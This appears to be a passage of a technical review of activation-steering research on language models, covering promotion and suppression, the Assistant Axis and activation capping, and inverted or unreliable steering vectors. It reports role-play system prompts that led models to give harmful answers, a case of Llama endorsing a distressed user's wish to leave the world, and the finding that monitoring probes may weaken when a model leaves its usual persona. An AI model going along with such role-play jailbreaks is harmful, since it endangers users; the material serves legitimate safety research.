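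Their own example also shows how closely promotion and suppression are linked in tasks like these. For a BoolQ question whose answer is "yes", they strengthened a single number in one attention head. This made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely, so it can equally be called promotion or suppression.

A researcher could test whether promotion and suppression are mirror images by keeping the same units and reversing the sign of every γ. If the units carry information about the right answer, accuracy should fall below the unsteered level. On a two-option test, strong enough steering should push accuracy below 50%, whereas a model that had merely broken down would answer at random and score about 50%.

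### Optimising a vector on one example

A researcher can also find a steering vector without averaging, by starting with a vector of zeros and using gradient descent to raise or lower the probability of one continuation of one prompt. Promotion and suppression then have separate objectives, so the researcher can compare them directly.

Let p be the probability of the continuation. Promotion tries to increase log p, and suppression tries to increase log(1 − p). If λ is the log-odds of the continuation, a small change in λ changes the two objectives at these rates:

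- promotion: 1 − p
- suppression: −p

The signs are opposite, so the first steps of the promotion and suppression searches go in opposite directions along the same line. Steering gets no closer to a mirror image than this, and the sizes of the steps still depend on the model's default.

| Probability without steering | Initial pull of promotion | Initial pull of suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
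| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If the model almost always gives the continuation, the example provides hardly any signal for promoting it further but a strong signal for suppressing it. The reverse is true for a behaviour that is absent by default.

After the first step, the two searches can stop mirroring each other, because the effect of changing the model's activations, and therefore the best next step, depends on where the last step ended. A suppression objective also specifies less than a promotion objective, because it gives only the text to avoid rather than every word of the desired text. If the text to avoid is a warm reply to a distressed user, the search could end at a cold reply, a refusal or nonsense, all of which satisfy the objective equally well. Adding a second target, such as a specific cold reply, removes most of this difference.

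We could then reverse the suppression vector and test whether it promotes the behaviour on new prompts. If it does, the search has found a direction that can both promote and suppress the behaviour; otherwise, the vector may only make one particular sentence less likely. Comparing the promotion vector with the reversed suppression vector would be less informative, since quite different vectors can have similar effects on behaviour.

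### Suppressing something the model does by default

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, tried to suppress a habit that a model shows throughout its reasoning, whereas most earlier examples concerned single answers. They used R1-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason at length before it answers. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the model checks its conclusions by another method or against particular cases about 13 times per response.

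The researchers had found a sparse autoencoder feature for this kind of verification. Adding it made the model verify more in 76% of the AIME responses they tested. They then subtracted the same feature at every reasoning step on the 2024 problems.

| Measure | No steering | Feature subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Verifications per response | 13 | 9 |
| Length of the reasoning | 14,000 tokens | 12,000 tokens |
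| Accuracy | 46.7% | 43.3% |

The habit weakened but did not disappear. The raw count of verifications fell by roughly 30%. Part of that fall reflects shorter responses, since verification per thousand tokens fell by only 19%, from about 0.93 to 0.75. The causation could run either way, because a model that verifies less will also write less. Accuracy dropped by the equivalent of one problem on the 30-problem 2024 examination, which is too small a change to interpret. Fang and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

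The 76% and the 30% don't show that promotion works better than suppression, because the first is the share of responses in which verification increased at all and the second is the size of a decrease. The researchers also selected the feature for promotion. They first kept features that raise the logits of words such as "another", "case" and "approach", then chose the ones that most reliably brought out the strategy when added. They did not run a similar selection for subtraction, which might have favoured a different feature.

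It is also unclear whether the subtraction acted on verification itself. The feature comes from the model's last layer, so subtracting it directly lowers the logits of the words that led to its selection. For promotion, Fang and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanation, that the feature works only by making those words more likely. Raising the logits of those words alone increased verification in only 27% of responses, and in one case the model wrote "another" but carried on testing values as before. The corresponding control for suppression would be to lower the logits of those words while leaving the feature unchanged. Without that control, we cannot rule out that the model only lost its usual way of introducing a check.

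Another difficulty is that the researchers subtracted the same amount at every token, although a sparse autoencoder feature is inactive at most tokens and there is nothing to remove there. Fang and colleagues suggest that constant suppression is too coarse and that a better method would adapt as the model reasons.

One way to adapt is to make the size of the push depend on the current activation. Let u be a direction of length 1, and let h·u be the activation's position along it. The edit is

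h′ = h − c(h·u)u

This is ordinary steering along u with a coefficient of −c(h·u) instead of a fixed number. Setting c = 0.9 removes 90% of h's component along u, and setting c = 1 removes all of it, which is ablation.

The edit can even be permanent. If the next step of the model multiplies h by a matrix W, then

Wh′ = W(I − cuuᵀ)h

where I is the matrix that leaves every activation unchanged. Replacing W with W(I − cuuᵀ) has the same effect on that step as steering before it. A fixed change to the weights can therefore act as steering whose strength varies from token to token.

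Suppose a single direction tracks looping, where a model keeps repeating a passage. The positions below are invented.

| Edit | Ordinary text | Start of a loop | Deep in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 4 | 10 |
| Subtract 4 | −3.5 | 0 | 6 |
| Subtract 9 | −8.5 | −5 | 1 |
| Remove 90% | 0.05 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Add 9 | 9.5 | 13 | 19 |
| Increase by 90% | 0.95 | 7.6 | 19 |

A fixed subtraction large enough to end a deep loop pushes the activations on ordinary text far outside their usual range. The proportional edit also ends the loop but barely changes the activations on ordinary text. It relies on zero meaning "no looping", which a researcher would have to check, as with ablation.

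The last two rows reverse the signs. Adding 9 moves ordinary text almost to the level of a deep loop, so it could start one. The reversed proportional edit makes an existing loop worse but barely moves ordinary text, so it can strengthen a behaviour that is present but can't create one that is absent. If a proportional edit suppresses a default behaviour and its reverse fails to produce that behaviour elsewhere, the failure isn't evidence against the direction representing the behaviour, because the component that the edit multiplies was close to zero.

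The promotion method of Feng and colleagues is proportional in the same way, although it works on single numbers instead of a direction. It enlarges signals that are already active for a given question. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, average accuracy over five tests was 78.2% without steering, 84.0% with the proportional change and 82.1% with a fixed change. The fixed change therefore kept most of the benefit. The model already answered most of these questions correctly without steering, so the relevant signals were probably present in most cases for a proportional change to enlarge.

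## Is the default itself a direction in the model?

In several assistant models, one direction measures how far the model is from its usual character. The default is more like a region near one end of that direction than the direction itself, and the region shifts with the prompt. This matters for trait vectors because telling a model to stop doing something it normally does may also push it out of its usual character. A vector for calmness could then partly represent the difference between the usual assistant and a different character.

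### Locating the default among 275 roles

In the earlier algebra, m0 stood for the average activation for the model's default behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* measures this average in three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and compares it with the same models' activations when they play 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and hive.

For each role, the researchers combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers. They chose questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. A judge model separated the answers in which the model fully took on the role from those in which it still identified itself as an AI. The researchers dropped any group with fewer than ten answers and averaged the activations in each remaining group at a middle layer. They call each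 average a role vector, although nothing is subtracted from it. To find the default, they asked the model the same questions with no system prompt, or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself", and averaged the activations in the same way.

They then used principal component analysis to find the main differences between the role vectors. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 of these components accounted for 70% of the variation among roughly 400 role vectors. The first component was much the same in all three models, with fantastical characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan at one end and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant at the other.

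On the first component, the default lay almost at the consultant's end, 0.03 away on a scale where the two most extreme roles are 0 and 1. On each of the next nine components, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, so it was not close to either extreme.

The researchers therefore defined the Assistant Axis as

axis = m0 − mean(role vectors)

using only the fully played roles. This is a contrastive vector whose positive set is the default itself, and like any other it depends on what the researchers subtract. They developed the list of roles with Claude Sonnet 4, and a list with fewer ghosts and more accountants would give a different average role and so a different axis. The axis does resemble the first component, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. But this isn't independent confirmation, because both come from the same roles.

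### Steering towards the default and away from it

To test steering away from the default, the researchers chose 50 roles near the assistant's end of the direction, such as lawyer and debugger. Models usually accept such roles while still calling themselves an AI. The researchers then asked questions like "What is your name?" Under moderate steering, all three models stopped identifying as an AI more often. Qwen, told to act as a debugger, normally gave its own name, but with steering it answered as Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years of experience. Gemma took on nonhuman characters more often than human ones, while Llama took on both equally often.

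Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose, especially in Llama and Gemma. The reversed axis therefore doesn't represent one specific alternative to the assistant. The researchers suggest that steering along it produces the average character at the far end, which differs between models.

A test of steering towards the default assistant used 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a system prompt that told the model to play a character willing to answer it. Without steering, between 65% and 89% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the model received only the question. Steering significantly reduced harmful answers, and the model usually redirected the conversation rather than refusing. For example, when Llama played an eco-extremist, steering changed its suggestion from vandalism and cyber attacks against a business to a boycott.

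When Zeng and colleagues steered towards default behaviours, those behaviours hardly changed. In the role-play test, the prompts had already moved the model away from its default, so steering could move it back. A direction can therefore promote a default that the prompt has suppressed. The test measured a return to ordinary behaviour, so it can't show whether the same direction leads to anything beyond the default. As with other cases of suppression, a comparison with random vectors would make the fall in harmful answers more informative.

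### Activation capping

The researchers also developed activation capping, which sets a minimum position along the axis. If e is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the minimum, the edit is

h′ = h − min(h·e − τ, 0)e

If h·e is above τ, the minimum in the formula is zero and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the edit adds exactly enough of e to raise h·e to τ. The next table uses invented positions and τ = 8.

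| Position before | After capping | After adding 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 12 |
| 12 | 12 | 17 |

Like the affine edit, capping sets a level, but only for activations that fall short of it.

The researchers set the minimum, τ, at the 25th percentile of the positions in 912,000 answers, some in the default character and some not. They report that this is close to the default assistant's average. The default lies near the end of the axis, so the percentile presumably counts down from the assistant's end. A minimum this close to the average also raises ordinary assistant answers that are below average. Capping one layer did little, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

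At the best setting, harmful answers to the role-play prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose that setting through a search that used the same evaluations, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller on new prompts. They also replayed several long conversations. In one, Llama had eventually endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

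These results suggest that leaving the default contributes to harmful behaviour, but the model's position on the axis doesn't determine what it does instead. When the researchers had Qwen play various roles and then asked a harmful question, the role's position correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers, between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

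### A similar axis before assistant training

Gemma 2 27B has both an assistant version and a base version. The researchers gave the base model the answers that the assistant version had written in its various roles, recorded the activations and repeated the analysis. The base model's first component had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the assistant version's, and the default answers again lay at one end.

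The vectors for individual roles were even closer across the two versions, with cosines above 0.99. However, plain averages probably contain a large common offset, which would raise the cosines. The comparison of components is better evidence because the researchers first subtracted the average over all roles. Both versions processed the same text, so the result shows that the base model distinguishes assistant-like writing from ghost-like writing, but doesn't show that it tends to produce either.

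To test what the axis does, the researchers took it from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base models as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". The base models then described supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist and consultant, more often, and a religious purpose less often. For "I would describe myself as", they more often chose words like "friendly" and "helpful".

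A base model hasn't learned to be an assistant by default, so this direction can't represent the base model's default. More plausibly, it represents a difference between kinds of speaker that the model learned from its training text, and assistant training later moved the model's usual position towards one end. The researchers reach a similar conclusion, and think that associations such as being an AI came later. However, pretraining text may include chatbot conversations, so a base model may have learned about assistants before anybody trained it to be one.

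*Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a LessWrong post, describes an attempt to produce the whole assistant character by steering. Its author left the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base unchanged and trained one vector for each of the model's 36 layers, or three per layer in the best runs. The training used gradient descent on example conversations, so the vectors are not contrastive. Together they contain between 92,000 and 276,000 numbers, while the model has about 4 billion weights.

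Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the steered model on 25 tasks for following instructions, helpfulness, coherence and ending its turn properly. The better vectors scored close to the official assistant version of the same model, falling short mainly at ending the turn. With one set of vectors, trained on 1,250 conversations, the model could typically sustain six to eight exchanges before it began writing the user's messages too. The author warns that the scores didn't always match the impression from using the vectors.

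The title overstates the result, because training vectors on conversations from a dataset made for fine-tuning assistants is itself a small amount of post-training. The experiment does show that adding the same vectors at every token is enough to bring out much of the default behaviour, at least in one small model. It doesn't show that the default is a single direction, since the method used dozens of vectors trained together by gradient descent.

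Reversing the vectors didn't reverse the behaviour. At a coefficient of −1, the model still wrote conversations but ended its turns far less often. At 3, it tended to write in Spanish whatever the input, and past about 4 it stopped immediately. The vectors brought out the assistant near the strength at which the author trained them, but raising the coefficient didn't move the model steadily from no assistant behaviour to more of it.

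### How the default could enter a trait vector

Besides the roles, the researchers used Anthropic's persona-vector pipeline to compute vectors for 240 traits, with negative prompts that called for the opposite of each trait. In their sample pair for "impolite", the positive prompt instructs the model to respond harshly and the negative prompt instructs it to respond politely. An assistant is polite by default, so only the positive prompt makes it act out of character. For calmness, only the negative prompt does so, because it has to make a normally calm model agitated.

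This suggests that whichever prompt asks the model to act out of character may also move it away from the assistant in general. The subtraction would then keep this movement along with the trait. In the earlier decomposition, most of the vector for a default trait is the step from the negative average to m0, and part of that step would be a return to the usual assistant.

The next table shows the effect with invented numbers. In the table, calmness, drama and the Assistant Axis are directions at right angles to one another, and the out-of-character examples are 6 units less assistant-like.

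| Trait | Positive average: trait / axis | Negative average: trait / axis | Vector: trait / axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm (present by default) | 5 / 10 | 1 / 4 | +4 / +6 |
| Dramatic (absent by default) | 5 / 4 | 1 / 10 | +4 / −6 |

The calm vector has a cosine of 0.83 with the axis, and the dramatic vector has a cosine of −0.83. Their cosine with each other is −0.69, so they look almost like opposites even though the traits are unrelated in this example. Subtracting the calm vector would make the model less calm, but would also move it further from the assistant, perhaps towards the theatrical characters at the other end of the axis.

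*The Assistant Axis* measures the cosines between the axis and the 240 trait vectors. Traits at the assistant's end include transparent, grounded and flexible, and those at the other end include enigmatic, subversive and dramatic. Four components in Gemma and Qwen, and seven in Llama, account for 70% of the variation among the trait vectors. The first component runs roughly from conscientious and calm to flippant and mercurial. The hypothesis predicts this order, with default traits at one end and discouraged traits at the other.

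However, we would expect the same order even if the trait vectors contained no general departure from the default. The axis is the default assistant minus the average role, so if the default is more transparent and less dramatic than the average role, the axis must contain some transparency and some lack of drama. The trait vectors may overlap with the axis only because it contains those traits.

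The size of the overlap also matters. If a trait vector has a cosine of 0.3 with the axis, the axis accounts for 9% of the vector's squared length, and at 0.8 it accounts for 64%. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) makes a related comparison in models that play the user's side of a conversation. It reports only modest cosines between a vector for the user's role and vectors for assistant traits. Most of the trait vectors pointed away from the user vector, most strongly those for accommodating, rational and cooperative. A few pointed towards it, including those for deferential and patient.

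Patience is among the traits closest to Llama's default in the other study. The models and methods may explain the difference, but so may the baseline, because a user and a ghost are unlike an assistant in different ways. There may therefore be no single "away from the assistant" direction that every trait vector could share.

To separate the two explanations, a researcher could have the model play the same role in both sets of examples, such as a calm pirate and an agitated pirate. Both roles depart from the default assistant, so much of that departure should cancel. If the calmness vector no longer overlaps with the axis, the original overlap probably came from leaving the default. If the overlap remains, calmness itself is probably part of the axis. The stories that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used for base models have roughly this form. Their "evil" examples contrast an Alex who wants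 to cause suffering with an Alex devoted to human wellbeing, so both sides describe a fictional character. Using the same stories in an assistant model would give a vector to compare with the one from the usual system prompts.

### Trait vectors under other personas

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) reports a similar experiment. The researchers recomputed trait vectors while prompting the model to adopt various personas. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness depended materially on the persona, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas.

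Since the subtraction cancels any fixed shift that a persona adds to every activation, the persona must change the difference between the two averages. The model may represent assertiveness differently when it plays different characters, or each persona may have its own defaults. For example, asking a timid clerk to be assertive takes the clerk out of character, while asking a general does not, so the two vectors would capture different departures from the default. The result fits both explanations, and it counts against treating the usual assistant's vector as the representation of the trait in every context.

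The differences also corresponded to differences in the behaviour that steering produced and in the performance of probes, which are simple classifiers that read a trait from activations. According to the abstract, probes and steering vectors may get worse as the model leaves its standard persona, which is when monitoring would be most useful. The abstract doesn't give a figure for the loss.

### One direction, a region or a mixture

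The default's position among the roles suggests that it is a region rather than a single direction. It is extreme along one component and ordinary along the others, so moving an activation to the assistant's end of the axis isn't enough to specify it. The default also differs between models. Of the 240 traits, it is closest to calm and methodical in Gemma, and to traits such as strategic, patient and diplomatic in Llama. *The Assistant Axis* describes the assistant as a mix of many character types, and says that the assumption that it is a linear direction is probably flawed. Some of what makes up the assistant may be in the weights without appearing in the activations.

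The region also shifts during ordinary use. The researchers simulated conversations of up to 15 turns with no system prompt. The models stayed near the assistant's end when helping with code, and mostly did so when helping with writing. They drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next answer's position, so the default depends heavily on what the user has just written.

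A trait can therefore be present by default on prompts where the model is less like its usual assistant. Zeng and colleagues found that empathy is a default on questions from people in distress, and emotional disclosure is among the kinds of message that lower the model's position on the axis. If we analysed an empathy vector using m0 from coding questions, we would be measuring from the wrong baseline.

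Language has a similar effect. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed a separate axis for each of 30 languages besides English in Qwen3-32B. The cosines with the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with higher values for languages with more resources. Noise doesn't explain the gap, since two independent runs of the same procedure produced axes with a cosine of 0.969. The axes still had similar associations. A tool that relates internal directions to words matched the axis first to "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages.

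Steering towards the default with the English axis should therefore have a weaker effect in some other languages. A step of length 1 along the English axis moves an activation 0.91 along the Spanish axis but only 0.38 along the Swahili one.

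## Does a vector that detects a behaviour also control it?

Researchers use the same steering vector to detect a behaviour, by measuring how far an activation points along the vector, and to control it, by adding the vector to the model's activations as it runs. A vector that detects a behaviour very well can still fail to control it, and adding some of these vectors suppresses the behaviour they detect.

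### Measuring along a direction and pushing along it

The detection score of an activation h is h·v, its dot product with the steering vector v. The AUC, a common measure of how well the scores work, is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

With a contrastive vector, the positive examples always score higher on average, because the gap between the two average scores is

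v·m⁺ − v·m⁻ = v·(m⁺ − m⁻) = |v|²

and a square can't be negative. Control depends on something else. Let g(h) be how strongly the model's output shows the behaviour when the activation is h. For a small coefficient, adding αv changes g by about

α(v·∇g)

where ∇g points in the direction in which g rises fastest. The detection gap depends on the activations that the examples produced, while ∇g depends on what the later layers do with an activation. The recipe for v never measures ∇g, so v·∇g can be positive, zero or negative.

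Something that indicates an outcome can also have a negative effect on it. For example, several fire engines in a street are good evidence of a fire, but sending more puts the fire out sooner.

Steering by adding αv also raises every activation's detector score by α|v|², whatever the model then writes, so a higher score after steering isn't evidence that the behaviour increased. To find out whether the vector is sufficient to produce the behaviour, we have to examine the output.

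### Vectors that detect a concept and suppress it

In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found vectors with a negative sign in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. They computed a separate contrastive vector for each attention head's output. The five concepts were wealth-seeking, myopia, refusal, truthfulness and a form of corrigibility that means accepting more harmful goals.

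They call a vector inverted if it separates the examples well, with the positive ones scoring higher, but adding it reliably suppresses the concept and subtracting it promotes the concept. A regular vector separates the examples equally well and steers in the expected direction. To make this exact, let S(α) be the average score for the concept when the researchers add the vector with coefficient α. They consider only coefficients at which the output is still sound. The two effects are then

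inverted effect = (highest S for α ≤ 0) − (lowest S for α ≥ 0)

regular effect = (highest S for α ≥ 0) − (lowest S for α ≤ 0)

An inverted vector has to meet three conditions, each with a threshold that the researcher chooses:

- Its AUC is high enough.
- Its inverted effect is large enough.
- The rank correlation between α and S(α) is sufficiently negative, so the concept weakens fairly steadily as the coefficient rises.

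The third condition is needed because a curve that rises and falls could have both a large inverted effect and a large regular effect.

Torop and colleagues searched for such vectors with multiple-choice questions. They separately steered each head with an AUC above 0.85 (0.8 for truthfulness), using more than 40 coefficients between −200 and 200. They discarded coefficients that produced invalid answers or made the model choose one option more than 80% of the time. For each of the 15 pairs of model and concept, they kept the three strongest inverted vectors and the three strongest regular ones, then retested all 90 on new questions. One inverted vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUC of 0.97, yet wealth-seeking fell at every step as the coefficient rose (a rank correlation of −1), and the inverted effect was 0.5.

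The equal numbers of inverted and regular vectors result from how the vectors were selected, so they don't indicate how common inversion is. The share of inverted vectors among all heads with a high AUC would be informative, because we would expect it to be about half if detection had nothing to do with the direction of control.

### Telling the two kinds apart without generating text

Testing every head by steering it and judging the answers is slow. Torop and colleagues therefore measure, in four steps, how steering one head affects the detection scores in later heads.

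1. Run the model on a set of questions without steering, and record a later head's detection score at the last token of each question. Call the standard deviation of these scores σ.
2. Add αv to the earlier head and record the later head's scores again. The average change divided by σ is the inner-product response, κ(α).
3. Repeat this for a range of coefficients. The slope of the best straight line through κ(α) is the representation response. In symbols it is Cov(α, κ(α)) / Var(α).
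4. Average the slopes over all the later heads that separate the concept well. Torop and colleagues call the result the spoof score.

Suppose a later head's scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. If adding a regular vector once raises the average to 6, κ is +0.5, and the head's output looks as though the concept were more present. If adding an inverted vector once lowers the average to 4, κ is −0.5, and the output looks as though the concept were less present. The paper also proves that a finite sample of questions is enough to estimate κ, with the number required growing as the inverse square of the allowed error.

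All the measurements come from the question alone, so the model doesn't have to write anything. For corrigibility in Gemma, the measurements for one coefficient took 3 seconds, while generating the answers to be judged took almost 3 minutes.

The spoof score was mostly negative for the 45 inverted vectors and mostly positive for the 45 regular ones. It separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.91, and its sign alone classified 81% of the vectors correctly. When the researchers kept only the 36 vectors with the strongest and most consistent effects, the AUC rose to 0.99.

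### Correcting the sign

Inverted vectors are a problem for methods that choose where to steer by how well a vector detects the behaviour, such as Inference-Time Intervention (ITI; Li and colleagues, 2023). ITI ranks attention heads by how well they separate the examples, then adds the vectors of the best ones, all with the same coefficient. If some of those vectors are inverted, they work against the rest. Torop and colleagues' only change to ITI was to reverse the vector of every head with a negative spoof score.

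They compared the two versions on free text, promoting and suppressing each of the five concepts in each of the three models. Both versions used the same search for the best number of heads and the best coefficient. The correction improved the result in 27 of the 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. All three failures were in Qwen, and the paper does not explain them.

The results for truthfulness in Gemma show how badly the uncorrected signs can interfere.

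| Method | Promoting: share of truthful answers | Heads and coefficient | Suppressing: share of truthful answers | Heads and coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.71 | | 0.71 | |
| ITI | 0.71 | 16 heads, 0.25 | 0.75 | 16 heads, −0.5 |
| ITI with corrected signs | 0.82 | 8 heads, 8 | 0.65 | 96 heads, −1 |

Without the correction, the attempt to make Gemma less truthful made it slightly more truthful. For steering towards truthfulness, the search selected a coefficient of 0.25, the smallest available, presumably because stronger steering didn't help. The corrected version could use a much larger coefficient.

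The 138% gain for corrigibility in Gemma may be relative to steering that did not increase corrigibility at all. The judge's scale ran from 1 to 4, so if the aim was to promote corrigibility, uncorrected ITI scored at most 1.7, while the unsteered model scored 1.75. Flipping the same number of heads at random would be a useful further control, to show how much of the improvement depends on flipping the right ones.

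### What the correction doesn't explain

Torop and colleagues call the negative response in later heads a "diagnostic correlate" of inversion, not an explanation of it. Researchers can use the response to predict that a vector will probably have the opposite of its intended effect, but it doesn't explain why a head whose output tracks a concept should push later heads away from that concept.

The signature also depends on the detectors whose reliability is in question. The researchers chose the later heads because they separate the examples well, but some of these heads may have inverted vectors too. A fall in such a head's score would then indicate promotion. Averaging over many heads reduces this problem if most of them are regular, but it may still account for some of the errors.

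One possible explanation is that certain heads are active during a behaviour because they help to restrain it. Another is timing. In the multiple-choice experiments, the vectors came from activations recorded after the answer's letter was already in the text, but steering has to act before the model chooses a letter. A direction that represents "the answer just given was the myopic one" would be an excellent detector, but there is no particular reason it would make the model give that answer. There is no direct evidence for either explanation yet.

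A model's default behaviour doesn't seem to determine whether a vector that detects a behaviour also controls it. On free text, the three unsteered models were truthful in 68% to 83% of their answers but scored only 1.55 to 1.75 out of 4 for corrigibility. Torop and colleagues found inverted vectors for both concepts in all three models.

Inverted vectors don't fit either reading of steering vectors well. On both readings, adding a myopia vector should make a model more myopic, either because the vector represents myopia (the content reading) or because it is a step from far-sighted examples to myopic ones (the adjustment reading). An inverted vector contains information about the concept, but adding it has the opposite effect. However, each of these vectors is for a single attention head. The results don't show that the usual residual-stream vectors, which combine the contributions of many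 heads, are inverted as a whole.

### Inputs on which a working vector backfires

A vector can also have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on some inputs. Reversing its sign would not help, because that would correct the effect on those inputs but make it wrong on the majority.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to study the effect of steering on individual inputs. They applied Panickssery and colleagues' method to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they added the vector multiplied by each of seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the log-odds of the answer that shows the behaviour over the other answer. They then fitted a straight line to the log-odds as a function of the coefficient, and called its slope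 steerability. A slope of 2 means that adding the vector once raises the log-odds by about 2, and a negative slope means that adding it lowers them.

Steerability varied widely across questions within every behaviour. For some behaviours, such as myopia, the questions formed two clusters, and in several sets steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions. Choosing a different layer didn't fix the worst sets. The same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so the problem isn't specific to one model.

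Part of the variation came from the answer format rather than the behaviour. The researchers had balanced the examples so that "A" and "B" were equally often the answer that showed the behaviour, but one kind of corrigibility was still easier to steer when that answer was "B", and a measure of self-awareness was easier to steer when it was "A". This differs from a default preference for one letter, which would change the log-odds before steering but not the slope. In some sets, the letters or the words "Yes" and "No" accounted for much of the variation, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

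### Agreement between pairs and separation between sets

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the examples used to produce the vector. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 of these question sets. Adding a single copy of the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, and on between 3% and 50% in individual sets. Two properties of the training activations predicted which sets could be steered reliably.

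The first is directional agreement. Each pair of examples gives a difference vector, and the steering vector is the mean of these differences. Agreement is the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. When agreement was high, steering had a larger effect and backfired less often.

Agreement between the individual differences also affects the steering vector's length. If the differences all have length L, the steering vector's length is L times their average cosine with it. In Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. That corresponds to average cosines of roughly 0.5 and below 0.25. Some of the link between agreement and effect size is therefore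 due to length, since a shorter vector has a weaker effect at the same coefficient. The link between agreement and backfiring is better evidence, because shortening a vector doesn't reverse its effect.

The second property is separation along the vector. Braun and colleagues measure it with the discriminability index,

d′ = |average of positive scores − average of negative scores| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

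where σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores. In the formality example, the averages are 2 and 10. If individual texts vary around them with a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 4. If the standard deviation is 8, d′ is only 1. For bell-shaped distributions, these correspond to AUCs of 0.998 and 0.76. The steering vector has a length of 8 in both cases, so its length doesn't tell us how well it separates the examples.

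Braun and colleagues compared behaviours at a single layer of the residual stream and found that better separation generally goes with better steering. Torop and colleagues found excellent separation with reversed control, but they were deliberately looking for exceptions, and they looked in single heads, so the two sets of results need not conflict.

According to the thesis, the effect of the answer letters is one case of low agreement. Suppose each pair's difference is b + t when the letter for the behaviour is "A" and b − t when it is "B", where b represents the behaviour, t represents the letter and the two are orthogonal. With balanced examples, t cancels and the vector is b. But if t is twice as long as b, each difference has a cosine of only 0.45 with the vector. This explains the low agreement, but it doesn't by itself explain why adding b works better for one letter than for the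 other, so something else must happen in the later layers.

Braun acknowledges in the thesis that the findings are correlations, and the experiments on prompts suggest that this caveat matters. Braun and colleagues computed vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and the answer's letter. Adding instructions or worked examples made the pairs agree much more closely but didn't clearly improve steering. The same instruction precedes every positive example, so it probably adds the same component to every difference, whether or not that component controls the behaviour. High agreement may be a symptom of a behaviour being easy to steer, in which case increasing agreement by changing the prompt wouldn't make steering easier.

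The seven kinds of vector also pointed in surprisingly different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, although they worked about equally well on average (see *Does the vector contain the trait, or only a way of producing it?*).

In the thesis, Braun also tried other detectors, including a logistic regression classifier. Its direction separated the examples with hardly any overlap, even for behaviours that the steering vector controlled poorly. This is weak evidence that a direction can detect a behaviour without controlling it, because the classifier was separating the same 1,000 activations it was trained on, and each activation has 4,096 dimensions. With fewer points than dimensions, a flat boundary can nearly always separate any two groups, even if the labels are random.

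### Does the default answer decide which inputs backfire?

Steering towards a behaviour that the model already shows may fail to strengthen it because of damage from the steering itself. In the formula of Xu and colleagues, this damage can weaken a strong default even when the push is in the right direction. A ceiling can't be the reason in these studies, because they measure log-odds, which have no upper limit.

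The next table uses invented numbers. Steering by one unit adds +0.4 or −0.4 to the log-odds, depending on the direction, then multiplies the result by 0.8.

| Unsteered log-odds | Vector subtracted | Vector added | Change when added | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 (behaviour is the default answer) | 2.08 | 2.72 | −0.28 | +0.32 |
| −3 (behaviour is absent) | −2.72 | −2.08 | +0.92 | +0.32 |

Braun and colleagues compare the results of adding the vector once with the results of no steering, so by their measure the vector backfires on the first question. Tan and colleagues fit a slope through the results of both adding and subtracting the vector. This cancels any damage that is equal in the two directions, so by their measure the vector works equally well on both questions. They still found sets in which almost half the slopes were negative, so this kind of damage can't be the whole explanation.

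The thesis contains indirect evidence against the default answer as the main cause. All seven kinds of vector were tested on the same questions in the same format, so the unsteered answer to each question never changed. If that answer decided the outcome, steering should backfire on the same questions with every vector. But agreement between vectors on individual questions was mixed, and the vector from worked examples alone even tended to work on questions where many of the others did badly.

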